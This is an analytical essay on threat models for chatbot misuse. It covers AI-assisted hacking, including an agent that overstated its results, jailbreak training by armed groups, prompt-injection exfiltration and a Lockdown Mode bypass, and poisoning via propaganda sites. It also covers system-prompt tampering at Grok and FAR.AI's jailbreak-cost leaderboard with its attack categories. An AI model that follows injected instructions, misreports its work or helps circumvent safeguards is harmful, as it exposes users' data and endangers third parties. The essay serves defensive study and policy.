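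Attacks have also become faster. Google's researchers described a criminal who used a coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign that collected thousands of credentials in under six hours. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said it was safe to assume that every threat actor now uses AI in some way, according to ITPro's *‘We can assume that all threat actors are using AI’*. When Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) came out that November, he added that attackers mostly still exploit known, unfixed flaws, only faster and at greater scale. In one example from the report, described in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, agents compare a program before and after a security update, work out which flaw the update fixed, and build an attack on machines whose owners have not installed it.

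None of these cases has a control group. The activist may have been a good programmer already, and nobody knows how many of the 14 intrusions would have happened anyway. Anthropic says that none of the hacking in its September report depended on a technique new to defenders, and that AI mainly made the labour cheaper. The evidence supports this better than the stronger claim in Anthropic's heading, that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers.

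### State-backed teams

In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign, which it named GTG-1002 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators told Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a security firm, and they split the attack into tasks that looked routine. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work against about 30 organisations, though only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also overstated its results and sometimes reported credentials that didn't work. Outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces they could use to check its account.

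The September 2026 report does publish such traces for several cases. One is a Russian espionage operation whose methods Anthropic found consistent with Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments tie to Russian intelligence. The operation's AI agents monitored whether security products could detect its malware, and when one could, they rewrote and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer detected it. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The hackers were already capable, so they gained time rather than ability, and new detections delayed them less than before.

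Other governments use the chatbot in place of staff. A consultant in Mali used a single Claude subscription to do most of the engineering on a surveillance platform that covers about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the platform kept working because it runs on local models. In northern Yemen, a group developing guided weapons assigned different Claude sessions to write code, research and review. It test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to ask why the test had failed.

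State-backed propaganda has so far given less cause for alarm. A French advertising agency that sold influence to clients used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and hardly anyone seems to have read them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) also describes an elaborate operation that reached small audiences.

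That October, OpenAI exposed a larger operation, a Russian front organisation in Latin America whose local employees apparently didn't know who they worked for. OpenAI placed it at the second-highest level of a scale that researchers use to rate impact, because politicians in several countries had apparently responded to its material. It was the first time OpenAI had given that rating. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, the operators had also asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for without having been involved. Part of OpenAI's evidence was the operators' reports to their superiors, so it had to separate real influence from boasting, and it could not corroborate every claim.

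### Why the counts don't add up

OpenAI and Anthropic count different things. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts over 40 networks disrupted and reported between February 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic's figure of 832 is a count of accounts, and it covers one year and one kind of misuse. A network might be one person or thousands of accounts, and a single fraudster may hold several accounts.

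The numbers are much higher for people who try to copy a model. They collect its answers, and its reasoning where they can get it, to train another model. The table above omits them because they want a model's general abilities and may have no particular harm in mind. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of such accounts each week, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to one campaign by operators affiliated with Alibaba. Alibaba is a competitor, so Anthropic has a commercial reason to publicise the accusation whether or not it is true.

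Comparisons are also harder because companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its September cases are the most notable and novel it has found and aren't typical misuse, so a tally of them would overstate how common spies are and understate how common petty fraud is. Companies also see only the misuse they detect on their own services. Anthropic notes that it can't follow an influence operation after the material is posted. OpenAI didn't disclose how many accounts the October operations had used. No published source gives the share of misusers who go undetected, so nobody can convert these counts into a rate of misuse per million users.

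Independent counts would help, but the available ones rely on the same news reports. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entries draw on press articles, with summaries generated by software, as in OECD's *Boko Haram Uses AI Chatbots to Enhance Bomb-Making and Attack Tactics* (2026), so the stories it lists have not been investigated a second time. The ordering still seems fairly reliable, because fraud and hacking appear in every company's reports, month after month, while violent cases are few and no developer has reported a mass-casualty biological or chemical attack that its chatbot made possible.

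### Violent individuals and groups

Records from two American bombings show what the attackers asked chatbots. After the Las Vegas explosion described earlier, police released the attacker's questions to ChatGPT, and OpenAI said the chatbot had replied with publicly available information and warnings against harmful or illegal acts. After the May 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, US authorities said records from an AI chat program, which they didn't name, showed that the bomber had looked up how to make powerful explosions. Both men died in their attacks, so fear that someone would later read their messages probably did little to deter them. The records don't establish whether the answers made the bombs more destructive.

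The fullest evidence on an armed group comes from Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. She held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. According to a summary of the study by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, former commanders told her that the group's factions had set up AI teams of five to 20 people, and that ISIS had supplied one faction with encrypted laptops, paid subscriptions and advice on getting past restrictions.

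ISIS has reportedly offered training in jailbreaking since 2023, and its trainees included Boko Haram commanders, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. Interviewees also mentioned deceptive prompts and multiple accounts, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). They used services including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek for purposes ranging from planning attacks to repairing weapons and designing explosive devices. One former fighter explained to Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy" (Washington Examiner, *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence*, 2026).

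This evidence has an advantage over the companies' reports because it comes from users and no developer chose which parts to publish. But it relies on former fighters' memories, and without the conversations themselves, nobody can separate what the chatbots contributed from what the group's experienced bomb-makers already knew. It is also hard to tell which generation of safeguards the fighters got past, because the Washington Examiner dates the interviews to 2025 and 2026, but the former members were describing what they had done before they left.

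Even so, the study is evidence that violent people do not always face the safeguards alone, because one person can use a jailbreak that another found. One trainer with the hobbyist's skill and the militant's aims can supply a whole organisation, and paid subscriptions greatly reduce the shortage of money that would limit a lone attacker.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Defenders can learn from past cases of common harms, but when they plan for biological and chemical weapons they have hardly any cases to draw on. Some people do want to use such weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that some former Boko Haram members said without reservation that they would. Most people with that aim lack the skill, which is why much of the debate is about how much skill a chatbot can supply.

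The September 2026 report includes what Anthropic believes is the first evidence any private company has published of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons. None of its five cases involves a novice. In one, a request for help with a grant application came through the covert platform for virologists. The application was for work at a military institute that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's classifier blocked the request. In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting bird flu to mammals. The classifiers kept this work off the stronger models, and Anthropic judged that the weaker ones gave mainly clerical help.

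In a third case, by contrast, a customer of the reseller mentioned earlier used Claude Opus 5 to draft a whole grant application in about an hour, on how poxviruses evade immunity, and the classifier allowed it. The proposed work aimed to weaken the virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

Calling these researchers misusers is only partly fair. They or their suppliers got around restrictions on where Anthropic offers its service, but the company doesn't claim that they intended harm, and the same work can lead to vaccines. Anthropic also checked 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It says the cases don't show that an attack with Claude's help is imminent. However, a classifier designed to keep novices away from known weapons mostly didn't block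 expert work on unfamiliar toxins, which the company says was intentional.

For novices, controlled trials are better evidence than incident reports. In January 2024 OpenAI gave 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students written tasks about planning a biological threat. Everyone had the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group also had GPT-4. Answers from people with GPT-4 scored higher for accuracy, by 0.88 points out of ten among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI was testing its own product, and the study tested written planning, not laboratory work.

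Hong and colleagues studied the question in the laboratory in a randomised trial published in 2026. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted tasks that together resemble part of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Some could use the chatbots of the time, and the others had only the internet. Four people in the chatbot group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). With so few completions, the main comparison can't rule out a fairly large effect in either direction.

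The results on individual tasks suggest a modest benefit. The chatbot group did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% in the other group, though this too fell just short of significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that a chatbot multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that chatbots made success less likely.

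This result is reassuring about mid-2025 models but is much weaker evidence about later ones. Anthropic says that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, and that it can no longer give that assurance about its current ones. No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to exist. The volunteers, who had one summer, also differ from the people in Juelich's interviews. No trial has measured how much a chatbot helps a team of 20 with paid subscriptions, a trainer and several years.

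## Harm when the user is not the attacker

The people in the previous section all wanted something that a developer would have withheld. A threat model built around them misses cases where the user means no harm but someone still gets hurt. An outsider may have tampered with what the chatbot reads, a distressed user may unintentionally steer a long conversation somewhere dangerous, or someone inside the company may change the instructions for every user at once.

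### Hidden instructions that take a user's data

Narayanan's hidden line about cows did no damage, but attackers can use the same trick to steal data. A chatbot today may have access to a long private conversation, uploaded files and, with the user's permission, an inbox. To steal from these, an attacker must first get the model to act on text hidden in a page or an email, and then get the data out. The second step can look ordinary. The service loads a web address containing the stolen text, and whoever owns that address reads the text in the server's log.

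Developers can try to block either step. To block the first, they train the model to ignore instructions that arrive inside a page, but the results vary widely between models. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, measures how often injected instructions compromise a model within 15 attacks. According to iAfrica, the rate was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model from Nvidia.

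A low attack success rate protects users less than it might, because attackers can test different wordings on their own accounts until one works, and only then put it on a page. As an invented example, if 50,000 people ask a chatbot to summarise that page and the wording works on one in a hundred, the attacker gets private data from 500 people by writing one paragraph.

OpenAI addressed the second step in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing requests, so that even a fooled model has trouble sending data out. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) describes how the security firm Check Point then found a way around it. ChatGPT can preview a web page inside a frame sealed off from the outside, but the frame could still open popup windows that weren't sealed. In the desktop application,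 data could leave without the user clicking anything. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026. A second firm, Parameter Labs, found a different flaw in the same component, which let an attacker take over the account of someone who opened a shared chat and clicked the preview once. Both findings show that an attack was possible, but not that criminals carried one out. Better refusal training would not have fixed either flaw, because both were in the software around the model.

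The user is the victim here, and the attacker may have no account to ban and only needs to publish a page or send an email. The provider sees a normal request from an honest person, but it can inspect the fetched page, which it cannot do with a malicious user's intentions. The model should ignore the hidden instruction and finish the task rather than refuse. If it gave up whenever a page looked suspicious, anyone who could post a comment under an article could stop chatbots from summarising it.

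### Text planted for chatbots to repeat

An attacker can spread a falsehood through a chatbot without hiding any instructions, by publishing it on pages that developers collect for pre-training or that the chatbot finds when it searches the web to answer a question.

The best-known attempt is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. A French government agency exposed it in February 2024, when it had over 190 sites in several languages, and it published more than 3.6 million articles that year, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks online falsehoods, counted only 207 false claims behind those articles (NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*). That is about 17,000 articles per claim, far more than any human reader needs. The German broadcaster NDR analysed the network's German site and concluded that it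 was written mainly for chatbots. Yet in NDR's test, chatbots cited the network in only two of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* (2026).

In March 2025, NewsGuard audited ten chatbots and warned about Russian propaganda in their answers, as summarised by Shumlianskyi (2025) in *Russia 'Infected' Chatbots with Propaganda*. A peer-reviewed study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, ran a similar test a month later and found a far lower rate of disinformation. It criticises NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for using obscure ones, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation along with answers that endorsed it. NewsGuard responds that some people do come to a chatbot with a false belief or bad intentions, so an audit should include questions phrased their way.

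Three audits followed in 2026. Demos, a British think tank, used stories from a sanctioned Russian organisation in its audit, according to Lasi.lv's *Pētījums*. The US public broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard on *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. The Global Disinformation Index published *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*.

| Audit | What it asked | Result |
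| --- | --- | --- |
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Questions on 15 false stories, to ten chatbots | 33% of answers repeated the story |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | 13 questions, eight times each, to four chatbots | 5% supported the claim; 8% cited a Pravda site |
| Demos, July 2026 | Questions on 50 stories in three languages, to five models | 16.6% amplified the story; 52% rebutted it |
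| NPR, July 2026 | 30 questions on 15 false stories, to six chatbots | About three-quarters debunked the story |
| GDI, October 2026 | Questions on stories that only Kremlin-aligned sites covered, to two models | 70% and 71% repeated the claim |

The results probably differ mostly because the studies asked different kinds of questions. GDI looked only at data voids, which are topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, so that a search returns whatever the propagandist wrote. In the peer-reviewed study, nearly all of the 34 answers that cited a Pravda site came from narrow questions about details that the mainstream press had not covered. The chatbots did well in NPR's test, which used stories that had already spread on social media and that NewsGuard had already fact-checked.

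GDI's headline figures also include answers that repeated a claim and then cast doubt on it. About a fifth of Claude Sonnet 5's answers and a third of Mistral Large's presented the claim as true. The auditors asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had captured a particular Ukrainian village. Some answers said there was no evidence of it, while others stated it as settled fact. A person who asks once can't know which kind of answer they got.

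Planting text is worthwhile for attackers because it can reach many users. In 2025 the Pravda network ran a fabricated story about Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament, and six of ten chatbots repeated it as fact, according to The Decoder. A jailbreak gives an answer only to the person who performs it, whereas this story could reach anyone who asked those six chatbots about it. Planted text still reaches only people who ask about its subject, and few people ask about subjects that nobody has covered. According to the peer-reviewed study, ordinary users are therefore likely to encounter such content rarely.

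That argument is weaker when the attacker can also get people to ask the question. A rumour on social media sends people to their chatbots to check it, and in the first hours the planted page may be the only one on the subject. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20,000 people ask on the first day and the chatbot confirms the rumour to a quarter of them. The attacker has then misled 5,000 people.

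The baseline matters as much here as it did for weapons. NPR found that chatbots left a false story wholly unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. The AI summaries that some search engines show above their results did worse than both. Someone who moves from a search engine to a chatbot may therefore be a little better protected on average, at least in English, the only language NPR tested.

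In this case the victims include people who never use a chatbot, such as the politician in the story. The attacker pays for websites, and the cost per person misled falls as more people ask. The provider can see which pages its search returned, but blocking known sites has not worked well so far. When GDI tested a blocklist of 191 sites on Claude, the number of answers with those sites in their search results fell from 30 of 34 to 1, but the number that agreed with the false claim hardly changed (10 and 13 of 34, too few to show a difference). Microsoft's Copilot stopped citing Pravda's sites in March 2025 and then cited the network's posts on VK, a Russian social network.

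Refusing to answer can keep a chatbot from repeating false claims, but it also keeps the chatbot from debunking them. In 2024 most chatbots declined most questions about news and politics, and 18% of their answers in NewsGuard's general audit contained false claims. A year later, when they had become less cautious, the figure was 35%, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). It is better for a chatbot to report who makes a claim and whether anyone independent has confirmed it. In the case of the Ukrainian village, Claude attributed the claim to the Russian defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation.

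### Distressed users and long conversations

Some harm involves no attacker. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. The chatbot might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that breaks its rules. OpenAI said only that parts of the model's safety training may degrade. A plausible reason is that the model writes each reply to fit the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, so each small departure from the rules makes the next one more likely.

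Delusions are harder to catch because each reply can be harmless by itself. OpenAI gave the example of a user who hasn't slept for two nights, feels invincible and says they can drive around the clock. The user hasn't asked for anything forbidden, but a chatbot that responds with friendly curiosity reinforces the belief, and a filter that looks for forbidden output doesn't flag the reply.

That October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many people are at risk:

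- About 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.
- About 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.
- About 0.15% showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

The company had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025), so the first figure comes to about 1.2 million people a week and the second to about 560,000. The groups overlap, and the estimates are rough because OpenAI accepted some false alarms to find more real cases. OpenAI also warned that the estimates could change materially. They don't measure harm that ChatGPT caused, because people in crisis would exist without it.

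A threat model should also include how many of those people got a dangerous reply, but OpenAI has not published that number. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, its automated graders found that the updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of cases, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI also claimed over 95% reliability in long conversations. The remaining 9% can't be multiplied by 1.2 million to estimate how many people got a dangerous reply, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty. The definition of a good reply is also uncertain, since the clinicians who rated answers for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

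OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) gives newer measurements. Safe replies in long test conversations improved by 50% where the risk was suicide or self-harm and by 16% where the user might harm someone else. These figures come from OpenAI's tests of its own product, and the company gave no starting rates, so the 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI also introduced safety summaries, which are short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later conversations for a limited time. They address a gap, because a person may mention despair in one chat and ask an innocent-looking question in a new chat days later.

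Families have gone to court, including Matt and Maria Raine, who sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork, and they allege that it later encouraged him to end his life. OpenAI responded that his misuse of ChatGPT caused or contributed to his death. It said that its terms prohibit asking for advice about suicide, and that he had told ChatGPT his suicidal thoughts began at age 11 (Thubron (2025), in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). The chat logs that OpenAI cited are under seal, so outsiders can't check either account.

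Another pair of suits concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. The complaints allege that ChatGPT confirmed his delusion that she was spying on him. In April 2026 a federal judge declined to dismiss the suit brought for Soelberg's estate as a duplicate of his mother's estate's suit in state court, which has since been consolidated with a dozen others (Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026)). The ruling did not decide whether ChatGPT caused either death. In November 2026 Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* (2026) still listed the Raine and Soelberg cases among the suits OpenAI faces.

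Lawsuits against OpenAI have continued. In October 2026 the parents of Mathias Habib, a Lebanese boy who died at 15, alleged that a conversation with ChatGPT that began with a question about Stoicism moved over three months to nihilism and a harmful view of suicide (LBCI, *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib*, 2026). They say that 23 days before he died, he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life, and nobody alerted them. If their account is accurate, it illustrates gradual drift well, because no single message before that one would have looked like an emergency. That same week eight US state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against the company (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

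OpenAI's defence in the Raine case treats the victim as the attacker. Whether or not this succeeds as a legal argument, it is a poor threat model. A desperate teenager who rewords a refused question resembles someone attempting a jailbreak, and a ban, the usual response to repeated attempts, would cut off a person who needs help. Measures that make attacks more expensive or threaten to expose the attacker would not deter this user, who isn't working within a budget or afraid of being identified.

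However, the provider can observe far more in these cases than in attacks that use hidden instructions or planted text, because the whole conversation passes through its systems. The evidence also usually grows with the danger. Deciding how to act on it is hard. In August 2025 OpenAI said that it might refer imminent threats against other people to the police but was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for privacy. Habib's parents want self-harm cases referred, at least when the user is a minor. Refusing to give a method of self-harm is plainly right, but refusing to talk to the user probably isn't. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT to withhold the dangerous detail, keep responding and direct the person to help. When a user has a delusion, there may be no dangerous detail to withhold, and the user needs the chatbot to disagree.

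### Instructions changed from inside

An edit to the system prompt changes every conversation at once, because the prompt comes before every user's message. In 2025 this happened three times with Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his social network X.

In February, users who asked Grok to show its reasoning found an instruction to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that an xAI engineer blamed an employee who had pushed the change thinking it would help, and said the company had reversed it. Early on 14 May, someone changed the prompt again, and Grok began answering questions about baseball and pictures of dogs with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI called the change unauthorised and said that whoever made it had bypassed its review process.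 VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* noted that xAI did not name the person or say exactly what had changed.

The July episode seems not to have involved a rogue employee. According to xAI's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update late on 7 July accidentally restored some old instructions, including one to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" before the company took it offline. There were other explanations. Musk had first said that Grok was too eager to please users who manipulated it, and Czopek notes that over the preceding weekend xAI had also told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

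An insider needs very little effort to attack a chatbot. A person with permission to edit Grok's prompt needed only a few sentences, while the Pravda network published millions of articles to influence some chatbot answers on some subjects. An insider's attack harms all the chatbot's users and, because Grok replies in public, the people abused in its posts.

In principle the company can see who made the change, when, and how the answers differed before and after. Outsiders see much less. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts after the May incident, which helps, but a prompt is only one way to change a chatbot. In April, tests had found that Grok was still holding back the criticism of Musk and Trump it had made earlier, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) inferred that the company might also be using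 other controls, such as further training. If the order comes from the top of the company, the attacker and the defender are the same people, and only an outside check is likely to catch the change.

Refusal does little here, since the users' questions are innocent and the service gives the developer's instructions priority over theirs. The model's training can still soften a bad instruction. In May, for example, one of Grok's off-topic replies mentioned that South African courts had called the genocide claim imagined. The direct remedies are the controls a bank applies to its own staff, such as requiring a second person's approval, trying a change on a small share of customers first, and being able to reverse it quickly. After the May incident, xAI promised stricter review and a team to monitor Grok around the clock, but the July update was live for 16 hours.

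## Estimating what a successful attack costs

An insider needed only a few sentences to change what Grok told everyone, but an outsider first has to find a way past the safeguards, and the resources this takes limit who can succeed. A threat model needs a rough estimate of the money, hours and accounts a successful attack takes. Published cost estimates run from $58 for one model to more than $14,200 for another. The cost depends on how the attacker searches as well as on the model, so these figures should be compared with care.

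### What open access gives an attacker

Someone attacking a public chatbot can practise on the system itself. They send a message, see whether it gets through, change something and send it again. A refusal usually delays them by a few seconds. Developers also sell access through an API, so an attacker can use a program to send the messages automatically.

Accounts are cheap to replace. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI safeguards. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he says that Anthropic has stopped people in China from creating Claude accounts, yet everyone he knows there has one. Resellers supply them, so a banned customer can buy another.

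Attackers also build on each other's work. Providers patch jailbreaks that circulate widely, so an exact copy from a forum often fails. But Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Security Leaderboard* that the idea behind a published jailbreak usually still works after the patch, and an attacker can use it to write a new version. Gleave was surprised by how untechnical the best ideas are, and compares them to "social engineering a rather credulous individual".

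### The arithmetic of retrying

Suppose each try has the same chance, p, of getting past the safeguards, and no try affects any other. The chance that one try fails is 1 − p, and the chance that N tries all fail is that number multiplied by itself N times. So the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

| Chance per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
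| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

Even if a safeguard fails only once in 1,000 tries, someone who sends a message every ten seconds has a 63% chance of getting through it in under three hours.

In practice, the outcomes of attempts are often correlated. If a classifier blocks a particular wording, it will probably block it again, so sending it 1,000 times gains little. FAR.AI measured the effect of repetition by asking four leading models 360 harmful questions, ten times each, without a jailbreak. Claude Fable 5 answered none in any run, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Grok 4.5 answered 15. Although Gemini refused almost every repeated question, it was easy to jailbreak with more varied prompts.

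Tries can also depend on one another in the attacker's favour. An attacker who learns from each refusal is more likely to succeed on the hundredth message than on the first, so the formula gives too low a chance of success.

Bans make an attack more expensive by forcing the attacker to get new accounts. In an invented example with the same 0.1% chance of success, each failed try carries a 1% risk of losing the account. An account then sends about 91 messages on average before it succeeds or is banned, and has a 9% chance of succeeding first. The attacker needs about 11 accounts, which add $55 to the bill at $5 each (also invented). The total number of messages is still about 1,000. Bans therefore deter people in proportion to what a new account costs them, and are much more effective if the provider can recognise a returning attacker.

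### FAR.AI's leaderboard

The most systematic estimate of what jailbreaks cost is the leaderboard that FAR.AI published in July 2026. Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and forums, and added a few of their own. Of these, 23 put the harmful request inside a frame, such as a role play or a document to complete. Another 21 add pressure or a false context, 17 disguise the text or turn it into an image, and six are follow-up messages sent after the model's first reply. An attack combines one frame with any number of the other techniques, but at most one disguise, which gives more than 100 million combinations.

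There were too many to test, so the researchers drew 1,000 at random and had one experienced red-teamer put together 500 more. They ran the 1,500 on each model through its API. The 360 requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the requests, which outside experts had reviewed, asked for technical details that are dangerous whatever the asker's purpose. The other half openly stated a harmful aim.

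To save money, the researchers tested in stages. They tried each combination on eight requests per domain and dropped it unless it worked on at least four. They then tried the remaining combinations on 24 new requests. If a combination worked on at least half of those, they tried it on all 72 requests in the domain. A combination that worked on at least three quarters of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

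| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert-guided | Total | Average cost of finding one at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

The counts are for jailbreaks that were universal in at least one domain. On Grok, 77% of the red-teamer's combinations met this standard, compared with 6% of the random ones. The prices are based on random search alone, so someone with the red-teamer's experience would probably pay much less.

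The researchers found no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok or Gemini, although they had found ten on the older Grok 4.3. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's own summary, claims that a $58 attack on Grok worked across every domain, but the full results don't support this. Gleave attributes the gap between biology and the other domains partly to developers having started with biology and to safeguards taking about a year to get ready for use. The gap suggests that both companies could have protected the other domains better.

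The $58 is also a simple average. FAR.AI divided its spending on random search by the number of jailbreaks it found, which implies that it spent about $3,700 on Grok. An attacker usually needs only one jailbreak and doesn't know beforehand which combination will work. Timm and colleagues therefore calculated the expected cost for someone who tries combinations in random order, screens each on eight requests, confirms the promising ones on 103, and stops at the first success. They also corrected for near-duplicates, because ten versions of one idea are harder to find by chance than ten unrelated ideas.

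By that measure, a universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 on Grok, depending on the domain, and between $307 and $581 on Gemini, excluding biology. For cyber on Grok, the simple division gave $24 and the fuller calculation gave $206. An attacker who skips the screening pays far more, up to $6,200 for cyber on Gemini. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried, so the ranking is more reliable than any single price.

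An automated judge, GPT-5.4 mini, scored every reply for compliance, relevance and harmful content. When FAR.AI staff labelled 600 replies by hand, they found that the judge had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If the misses were spread evenly, a combination would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%, so the totals for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. This error is less worrying for the stronger models, because the staff found no jailbreaks among 200 replies from two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

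Nobody checked whether the answers were correct. The judge compared them with a list of points taken from the answers of a jailbroken DeepSeek model, so a reply could score well by repeating that model's mistakes. The price is for a detailed, relevant answer, and a correct one could cost more.

### How finding nothing becomes a dollar figure

The lower bound of $14,200 comes from applying the retry formula in reverse. Suppose that 0.3% of combinations were universal jailbreaks. The chance that 1,000 random combinations would include none is 0.997 to the power of 1,000, or about 5%. Having found none, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the share is below 0.3%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly three divided by the number of tries.

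If fewer than 0.3% of combinations work, an attacker who picks at random has to try at least 333 on average to find one that does. Multiplying that number by the cost of testing each combination gives a lower bound on the average cost of a successful attack. At a hypothetical $40 per combination, the bound would be about $13,300. FAR.AI's calculation has more parts, but it derives a cost bound from zero successes in the same way.

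A bound like this depends heavily on the tester's budget. If FAR.AI had run ten times as many combinations and still found nothing, the figure would have been about ten times as high for the same models. Its report also gives the same $14,200 for Claude, for GPT, and for Grok and Gemini in biology, whether or not the attacker skips the screening step. Separate estimates for each model would probably differ, so the figure looks like a common ceiling on what this test could measure. It therefore can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol.

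Several of the items left out of the figure would make a real attack more expensive. FAR.AI counted the API charges of an attacker who already has its toolkit, but not the work of building one. The tests also didn't measure the cost of replacing banned accounts.

The estimate also leaves out factors that make an attack cheaper. A person who needs one answer can settle for a narrow jailbreak, which the researchers didn't count, and someone with a good sense of what works doesn't pick attacks at random. The red-teamer's 500 combinations also failed on both of the stronger models, but this is limited reassurance because one person compiled them without targeting a particular model. The biggest omission is adaptation, since all 1,500 attacks were fixed in advance. FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health" in its summary, and some attackers could pay less than $14,200.

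### Attacks that learn from refusals

A fixed attack sends the same messages whatever the model replies, while an adaptive attack uses each reply to choose the next message. Similarly, guessing a number between 1 and 1,000 takes about 500 guesses on average without hints, but at most ten if you hear "higher" or "lower" after each guess. A chatbot's refusals are poorer hints than these, but they still give the attacker some information, which a test with fixed attacks doesn't use.

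Timm and colleagues left out adaptive methods because each one needs its own search against the live model, which would have cost too much across so many attacks. They say these methods can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress, so the test is weakest for the two models that passed it.

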